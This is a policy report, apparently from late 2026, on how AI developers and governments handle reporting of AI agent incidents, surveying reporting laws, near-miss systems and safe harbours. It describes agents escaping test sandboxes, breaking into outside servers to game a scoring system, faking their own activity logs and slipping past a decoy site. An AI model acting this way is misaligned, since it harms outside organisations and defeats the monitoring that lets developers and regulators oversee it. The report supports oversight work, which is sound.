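In every case where the developer discovered the incident and both lags are known, the developer took longer to detect the incident than to report it. A rule requiring companies to report within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the 83-day delay in the Medicare case by about 28 days. To eliminate most of the remaining delay, OpenAI would have had to review its agents' activity in June rather than August.

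### Reasons for delay, and the governments' answers

OpenAI says the Medicare delay happened because it wanted to give the affected agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Waiting to report an incident can be useful because early reports are often wrong, and an agency that receives many mistaken ones may stop paying attention. In its first statement on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI said that the agents had broken in to obtain the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents had broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. A week after the statement, OpenAI also had to add that its models had used accounts on four other services.

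Even so, the first statement was useful. People defending a server need to know which flaw the attacker used and which passwords to change before they need to know the attacker's motive. Services Australia confirmed the Medicare flaw from a five-paragraph email within two working days of starting work on it. OpenAI could probably have written most of that email in August. In the meantime, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

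OpenAI also showed in July that it could move quickly, when it went public one day after making the connection. By then Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was waiting for an explanation, whereas nobody in Canberra knew there was anything to ask about. That may explain the difference, because a company has much less reason to hurry when it alone knows that something has happened.

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also objected to the breach itself, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). His government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The released emails show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before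 they were ready to do so. The Philadelphia police also called the delay in their case unacceptable.

The American response to the Hugging Face attack has mostly come from the states. Besides the Alabama subpoena, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A European Commission spokesman said of the wiki case that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company will take. The Commission had not announced any enforcement step when TNW reported on the filing.

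### How far the cases can be generalised

These cases show that delays of two to three months happen at leading developers, even when the affected party is a public authority. But they include only incidents that someone found and disclosed, so they can't be used to estimate how common such delays are.

The measured delays are also probably too short, because the table can include only incidents that had come to light by early December 2026. For an incident from mid-June, that means within about five and a half months. If half of all incidents came to light within three months and the other half took a year, someone counting the summer's incidents in December would see only the first half and would conclude that incidents take at most three months to come to light.

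The number of incidents is even harder to estimate. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that the attack had prompted. Cases may therefore have clustered in the second half of 2026 because companies started looking, rather than because agents started misbehaving more often. If so, there were probably similar incidents before the summer that nobody has found. Companies that searched less thoroughly would also appear safer than those that searched hard and published the results.

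Nearly all the cases also come from training or testing inside a few large companies, which keep detailed records of what their agents do. The delays could be much longer where no developer holds such records, as with open-weight models.

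## What the law requires companies to report, and how fast

Few, if any, of the AI incidents of 2026 clearly fell under a reporting law written for AI. The deadlines in these laws are all shorter than the at least 29 days that OpenAI took to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. But a deadline applies only if the event meets the law's definition of an incident, and most AI laws define incidents by serious harm. An agent that breaks into a server and copies some data usually hasn't done enough harm to count.

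| Law | Who must report | Trigger | First report due | Recipient | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities or the AI Office | Probably from December 2027 |
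| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any suitable authority | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A state agency | From the start of 2027 |
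| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products | Exploited flaw or severe security incident | 24 hours | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reporting since 11 September 2026 |
| US CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | CISA | Needs a final rule to take effect |
| China's incident-reporting measures | Network operators | "Relatively major" incident or worse | 1 hour or 4 hours | Cyberspace and other authorities | In force since November 2025 |

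### The EU's two duties

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The article's only deadline is "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines for the first report:

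- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company therefore doesn't have to finish its investigation before it reports. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited to report because its investigation was unfinished. According to act legal, the Commission has also published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

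Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the provider has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for any other serious incident. The article was due to take effect in August 2026, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. But the EU's digital omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postpones the rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In practice, the duty to report is therefore unlikely to start before December 2027.

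Breaking the reporting rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

Companies report to different authorities under the two articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them. The omnibus partly fixes this. When one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office now supervises the system and receives the incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But if a bank builds a credit-scoring system on another company's model, the bank will presumably report to a national authority and the model's developer to the AI Office. Nobody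 has to compare the two reports, even if the same flaw caused both incidents.

Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that a single agent fails on a single occasion. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents worked together.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer's incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

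The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but the office doesn't have to review their reports.

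Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The state could learn of a danger from these summaries before any incident, although their quality depends on how thoroughly the company looked for risks.

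Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general enforces, according to O'Melveny. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, a small fraction of the EU's maximum penalty.

New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident but allow only 72 hours to report one (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). New York's reports must contain the same four items as California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The state will fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Engadget, *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*). New York also gives its new oversight office the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it may be able to fill some gaps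 without a new law.

Developers may have more time to report than the 72-hour deadline suggests. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes wording under which the 72 hours start once the developer has determined that a critical safety incident has occurred. That wording predates the final text of March 2026, but the same problem arises in any law that counts from the company's own discovery. A developer might know on Monday that its agents broke into a server and take another month to decide whether they also deceived the developer.

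### Cybersecurity laws that also catch AI

General cybersecurity laws usually apply whether or not AI was involved, and their deadlines are mostly shorter. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software on sale in the EU. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. An incident can count as severe even if it has caused no harm, as long as it could damage a product's ability to protect sensitive data.

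This could help with cases like the Hugging Face attack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages. If another company sold that service's software in the EU, it might now have to report such a flaw within a day of learning about it. But the Act defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and it is unclear whether an agent acting without instructions counts as one. The Act also mostly excludes online services that aren't part of a product, so it probably doesn't cover a model that customers reach only through an API.

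In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is meant to require companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The requirement starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target date for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report AI "breakouts". CIRCIA would mostly cover victims, who often don't know that an AI agent attacked them.

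China has the shortest deadlines. Under measures that took effect on 1 November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report a "relatively major" incident or worse, and most other network operators have four hours. A leak of more than a million people's personal data counts as relatively major, as does a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan. A company can't learn much in an hour, so the first report can contain little detail. The company must file a fuller report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

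Researchers disagree about whether China also has a reporting duty specifically for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only China and the EU as having such mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Mengesha and colleagues leave China out of their count for May 2026. The difference may come from China's 2023 rules on generative AI services, which require providers to report illegal content and lawbreaking users to the authorities. These rules cover some of the misuse that concerns security agencies, but someone interested mainly in malfunctions might not count them as incident reporting.

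### The Hugging Face attack under California's law

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and the Hugging Face attack was far below either threshold.

The remaining kind covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" in place. The model must have done this outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

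Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already examined the conditions in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and found all of them uncertain. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide it. Arnold and Llerena thought the evaluation condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, says the law expressly excludes the kind of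 test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, since the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself.

Later evidence makes the deception easier to establish. Mission Local reports that an outside investigation found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks a lot like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. The investigators published their findings on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke.

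SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the Hugging Face attack involved both. But the agents caused limited damage and hurt nobody. Arnold and Llerena argue that the attack fell far short of a mass-casualty event, and that most improvements in AI models increase the potential consequences of their actions to some degree. The state's conclusion is defensible, but it depends on how much added risk counts as "material", which the law doesn't specify.

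Under these conditions, a company has to work out whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown before it knows whether it must report, although one purpose of a report is to help the state answer those questions. The company also makes the first judgement alone, so if it decides that an incident doesn't qualify, the office may never hear of it.

Mission Local writes that SB 53 didn't cover the other break-ins of 2026 either (the cases at Anthropic and Meta, and the German wiki). Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout has clearly met the states' common definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If no incident is reportable, outsiders can't tell whether a company is obeying the law.

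### The same attack under EU law

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. It is less clear whether the law required it to.

Under the AI Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment". According to DLA Piper (2025), industry has criticised many of these terms as vague or undefined.

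The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit easily into any of the four kinds. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably doesn't cover it, because the attack didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The point about fundamental rights is the least certain, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If the agents had copied many Europeans' personal data, it would be easier to call the attack a serious incident.

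Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the attack was reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be. The Commission's documents support the first claim. According to Fischer and Presta, the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice gives such breaches their own five-day deadline. The phrase "directly or indirectly" is also broad enough for a company that had to replace thousands of stolen passwords and rebuild its servers to say that the breach indirectly led to serious harm to its property. But the guidelines are not binding, and a developer could challenge them in court.

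Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a separate doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and the model that did most of the hacking was unreleased. GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently been released, which gives the AI Office a stronger claim over its part in the attack. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases.

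Companies will probably follow the Commission's broad reading for now, since the Commission receives the reports and can impose fines. OpenAI's decision to file is consistent with that, although a company may also file just to be safe.

A company's report may not contain what the authority needs. The AI Office judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked, among other things, how many incidents there had been, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). If the Office had to ask that, the formal reports can't have given it anything close to a full picture.

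### RubyGems

OpenAI set its threshold for reporting somewhere between the Hugging Face attack and what its agents did at RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, partly by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit flaws.

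A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

If OpenAI is right about the facts, a narrow reading is reasonable, because nothing serious happened. If the researchers are right, the agents tried to break in but apparently did little or no damage, and the AI Act's definition probably still doesn't cover the attempt. An authority would want to know about it anyway, because an agent that altered a popular RubyGems package could affect thousands of companies within days. Programmers install these packages automatically and build them into their own software. A warning after a failed attempt would give the registry time to fix the flaw, whereas a warning after a successful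 one would mainly help the victims clean up.

News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI filed an EU incident report about the German wiki. TNW wrote in September that it had, while Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. The Commission doesn't publish incident reports, so outsiders have to rely on what its spokespeople confirm to journalists.

### Harm done or risk created

Most of these disputes arise because a law can require a report either when harm has happened or when an event shows that harm has become more likely. The AI Act and three of California's four categories require a report when harm has happened. California's deception category and the Cyber Resilience Act require one when harm has become more likely.

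Harm has advantages as a trigger for reporting. Companies can usually tell whether someone has died or a power station has stopped, and a prosecutor can prove it. Risk is a matter of judgement, so two honest companies may report very different numbers of events. A harm threshold also keeps reports few enough for a small office to read them all.

But the reports arrive too late to give early warning, at least to the first victims. Arnold and Llerena add that a law which covers only mass casualties and enormous losses gives the government little information it would not get anyway. The government would hear about an event that kills 50 people without a reporting form. The form might still show that an AI model was involved, but that is a small benefit for a law whose stated purpose includes alerting the authorities to emerging risks.

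The burden of a lower threshold depends mostly on how low it is. Suppose ten developers each run agents ten million times a month. An agent tries to get around a limit in one of every 100,000 runs, and one in a hundred of those attempts reaches an outside company's system.

| Events that companies must report | Reports a year | Staff needed at 4 hours per report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches an outside system | 120 | About a quarter of one person |
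| Agent tries to get around any limit | 12,000 | About 27 people |

The numbers are invented, but the smaller total is plausible. Companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in 2026, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), and two or three competent analysts could have read every report. The authority could therefore probably handle mandatory reports of break-ins at outside organisations with a small staff. If companies also had to report every blocked attempt, it would need a much larger staff or software to sort the reports.

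Companies bear costs too. When CISA proposed the CIRCIA rule, it expected about 210,000 reports over roughly a decade, at a total cost to companies and the government of about $2.6 billion, or around $12,000 per report including the cost of setting up the system. At that rate, the 120 reports in the example would cost about $1.5 million a year, which is trivial for the companies involved, but the 12,000 reports would cost nearly $150 million.

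Reporting may burden companies less by costing money than by taking up engineers' attention, because the engineers who can explain an incident are often the ones trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would get in the way, the law could require only a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the incident is over. For less urgent events, companies could report periodically and in anonymised, aggregated form. Aggregation saves work, but it makes the reports less useful for warnings, because an authority that learns in October that several agents exploited the same flaw in July is too late to give an early warning. Companies should probably report a flaw to the authority at once if other companies still have it, even if nobody has been hurt.

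A lower threshold could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If a duty to report depends on the result of a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company can avoid reporting by doing a worse one. It can also avoid reporting by monitoring less. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching its old records, and under a strict reporting law it would have had a legal reason not to search. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, or by being more lenient with companies that report their own incidents. Victims may reasonably object to leniency if reporting an incident protects the company from its consequences.

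### Proposals to change the duties

California is the most likely to change its law soon. In early December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, Lost Coast Outpost reports. The lower threshold alone would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable as a harm, since nobody was hurt. But the bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like those of the past year, which matters more for early warning. The bill can move forward when the legislature returns in January.

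Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Newsom's administration has since sent the legislature dozens of recommendations on AI.

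Arnold and Llerena would go further, basing the duty to report on how much an event would change the government's understanding of risk. Companies would report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology, or reveal a security failure. The proposal covers model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. Because what counts as unexpected changes every few months, Arnold and Llerena want a regulator to be able to update the list without new legislation. But "unexpected" is even harder to define than "deceptive", so the regulator would need to publish examples.

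GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that reporting laws cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove the doubt about whether the rules in California and the EU cover tests. It also recommends that laws specify which data companies must preserve and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. It further recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports. Requiring companies to preserve data would support the other measures, because an authority can't investigate an incident if the developer deleted its logs after 30 days.

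In *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie's Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 as a first step towards producing evidence for later policy. They say California will need to ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents and decide how to sort it. Sorting will matter more if Assembly Bill 1 passes, because the Office of Emergency Services could go from almost no reports to dozens a year.

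None of these changes guarantees that a report reaches the people at risk. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August. If a law had covered the breach, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, and a 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August. But under SB 53, companies report to the California state government. The state may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't have to. The list does not include foreign governments or the organisation whose server the agent broke into.

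## Near misses and voluntary reports

Most AI reporting laws don't cover near misses, so authorities learn of them mainly when someone chooses to report one. Aviation has relied on voluntary reports for 50 years, partly because of an accident in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and nearly crashed the same way. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

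### How much earlier near misses appear

Near misses tend to come before accidents because there are more of them. Suppose AI agents across the industry get past a certain safeguard twice a week, and one time in a hundred this causes serious harm. On average, the first harm would come after about 50 weeks. If companies reported only a tenth of the harmless cases, the first report would arrive after about five weeks, and the chance of the harm coming before any report would be only 9%. A voluntary system can therefore give early warning even if companies keep most events to themselves, as long as the near misses and the harm have the same cause.

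Nobody knows the ratio of near misses to harm for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites hospital studies in which 82% of safety events caused no injury, 18% caused minor injury and fewer than 1% caused serious injury. It also gives an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as harm, whereas harmless events in the hospital figures outnumber harmful ones by less than five to one. The ratio depends on the industry and on what people count. Johnson reports that many researchers at the AI developers think hundreds or even thousands of AI agents may have escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. Companies have disclosed dozens of such cases.

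The definition of a near miss also isn't settled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* defines it as an event that could have caused real-world harm but didn't. NIST, NSA and CISA define it as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

A case from October shows how the definitions differ. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice got back to the real one. Nobody was harmed, so this was a near miss under the first definition. Under the agencies'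 definition it was probably a full control incident, because the agents got around a limit their operator had set.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes a test for incidents that doesn't depend on harm. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the release is safe enough, and any later event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident. If the developer had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, a single escape would count, even if the agent then did nothing.

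### Why companies keep quiet

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that the same details help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. Companies have reason to fear this, as the states' legal demands on OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack showed.

Publicity can also hurt a company's sales, especially if its rivals stay silent about similar events. A detailed account may give those rivals information about unreleased models, or show attackers a weakness that the company hasn't fixed.

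A purely self-interested company would report an incident only if

cost of reporting < chance that it comes out anyway × cost of being caught hiding it

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in lawyers, lost sales and fines, and being caught hiding it would cost $30 million. The company would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in three. For a near miss with no victim, the chance is usually much lower.

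Companies' own promises don't add much. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI said it had formal incident response plans with thresholds for escalation. The institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Anthropic itself reported its model's 20 visa applications to the US government, so companies sometimes come forward when they could perhaps have stayed silent. But the State Department learned of them on 8 October, more than four months after the first application.

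### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots have a reason not to tell it about their mistakes. In 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened on a form. A separate strip holds the person's name and contact details.
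2. At least two NASA analysts, usually retired pilots or controllers, read the report within a few days. They may telephone the person to ask for more detail.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. It removes other details that could identify the person.
4. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA, an airport or whoever else can fix it. NASA can't order anyone to act.
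5. NASA puts some of the anonymised reports in a public database.

The returned strip gives people a reason to report. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, the pilot can use the strip to prove that NASA received a report within ten days. The FAA may still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* lists the exceptions, which are accidents, criminal offences, deliberate violations and repeat offenders. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports themselves in enforcement, except for accidents or crimes.

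NASA has received more than two million reports, and in recent years has typically received around 100,000 a year. The reports are not a random sample of what goes wrong, because a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to report than one who doesn't. NASA also doesn't verify most accounts. If reports of pilots flying at the wrong altitude doubled in a year, pilots might be making more such errors, or the FAA might have become better at catching them, leading more pilots to seek protection from penalties.

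The reports can still show that a hazard exists and how people came to make a mistake. They also give a rough minimum for how many people made it. If 500 crews separately report misreading the same chart, probably at least about 500 did, and the publisher should correct the chart without waiting for a reliable estimate of the total.

Voluntary reporting would be harder with AI than in aviation. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but there are only about a dozen frontier AI developers, and a detailed report about an unreleased model would often identify its developer. Pilots also know that a controller may have seen their mistake on radar, so protection from penalties gives them a reason to report. An AI company may be the only party that knows about a near miss, in which case that protection gives it little reason to report.

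Part of the ASRS design would carry over easily to AI. ASRS takes reports from individuals, and an AI version could accept them from engineers as well as companies. Reports could go to an agency without enforcement powers over AI, such as NIST. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* found that systems can combine learning about safety with holding people to account, but rarely do. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie cyber incident reporting to the public purposes it serves. For early warning, quick and honest reports matter more than reports that can support a prosecution.

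### The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA

The US agencies' guidance of October 2026 sets out ten voluntary practices, which cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. It is aimed mainly at organisations that train or test capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine it was told to leave alone causes only a control incident.

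This helps explain why the agencies don't treat actions that an attacker instructed, for instance through prompt injection, as primarily control incidents. The definition of a cybersecurity incident already covers many such attacks. The remedies also differ, since a company can block a malicious web page but may have to retrain or confine an agent that breaks limits by itself. If authorities counted the two together, a rise in attacks could look like a change in how models behave.

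A company often won't know at first whether an attacker was involved. It should probably report the event anyway and classify it later, because finding the malicious instruction may take weeks. The company can find the instruction only if it kept records of what the agent read as well as what the agent did.

For that reason, the advice on evidence matters as much as the definition. According to Hoefer, the guidance calls on companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause. It also calls on them to write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume. Agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their log, so an ordinary log is not enough.

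For reporting, the guidance advises companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, it also creates channels for telling the three agencies about incidents and near misses. The agencies advise companies to set criteria and severity scores for both in advance, but list severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, companies may rate the severity of similar events differently.

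The agencies' messages are not entirely consistent either. NSA (2026) described control incidents in its press release as significant actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance itself includes actions that affect nobody outside the company. A company that read only the press release might conclude that it needn't report an agent it caught inside its own network, although other developers could learn from such an event before anyone gets hurt.

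### The White House's demand

In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) told AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to remedy any harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. The statement named no penalties or means of enforcement.

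Reporting probably isn't a legal duty. A White House task force can't normally impose one on private companies by issuing a statement, because that takes a law or a regulation based on a law. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

The government has other ways to apply pressure. Several developers want federal contracts, and Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force is carrying out an accord with six frontier developers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Membership could contractually require companies to report incidents, but a body funded by its members might be slow to expel one of them.

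At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The process is meant to cover breaches and hacks as well as cases where a model crosses a limit on its own. The task force started work with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which would fall in about mid-February 2027. In November, NIST also listed sharing incident information as future work. For now, a company that wants to report a near miss has a demand from the White House and voluntary channels to three agencies, but no single process that covers both.

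### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026 makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
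5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by testing safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and make sure that the rest of the industry learns the lessons.

In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) supports the calls for preserved data and independent investigations, and criticises the state laws for requiring reports without specifying what evidence companies must keep or what investigation follows.

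Mandatory reporting of near misses is the hardest recommendation to put into practice. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company failed to report something that only its own staff saw and that harmed nobody. The law might therefore need to limit mandatory reporting to a short list of events that leave clear records, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test environment, and leave other near misses to voluntary reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed a similar mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

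### What a safe harbour would protect

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. For incident reports, the protection could take several forms.

| Protection | What it does | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Keeps the report from the public and from rivals | Regulators can act on it |
| Limits on use | Stops regulators or plaintiffs from using the report as evidence | They can prove the same facts in other ways |
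| Lower penalties | Reduces or cancels fines for what the company reported | Victims can sue |
| Immunity | Removes legal liability for the incident | Very little, apart from any exceptions |

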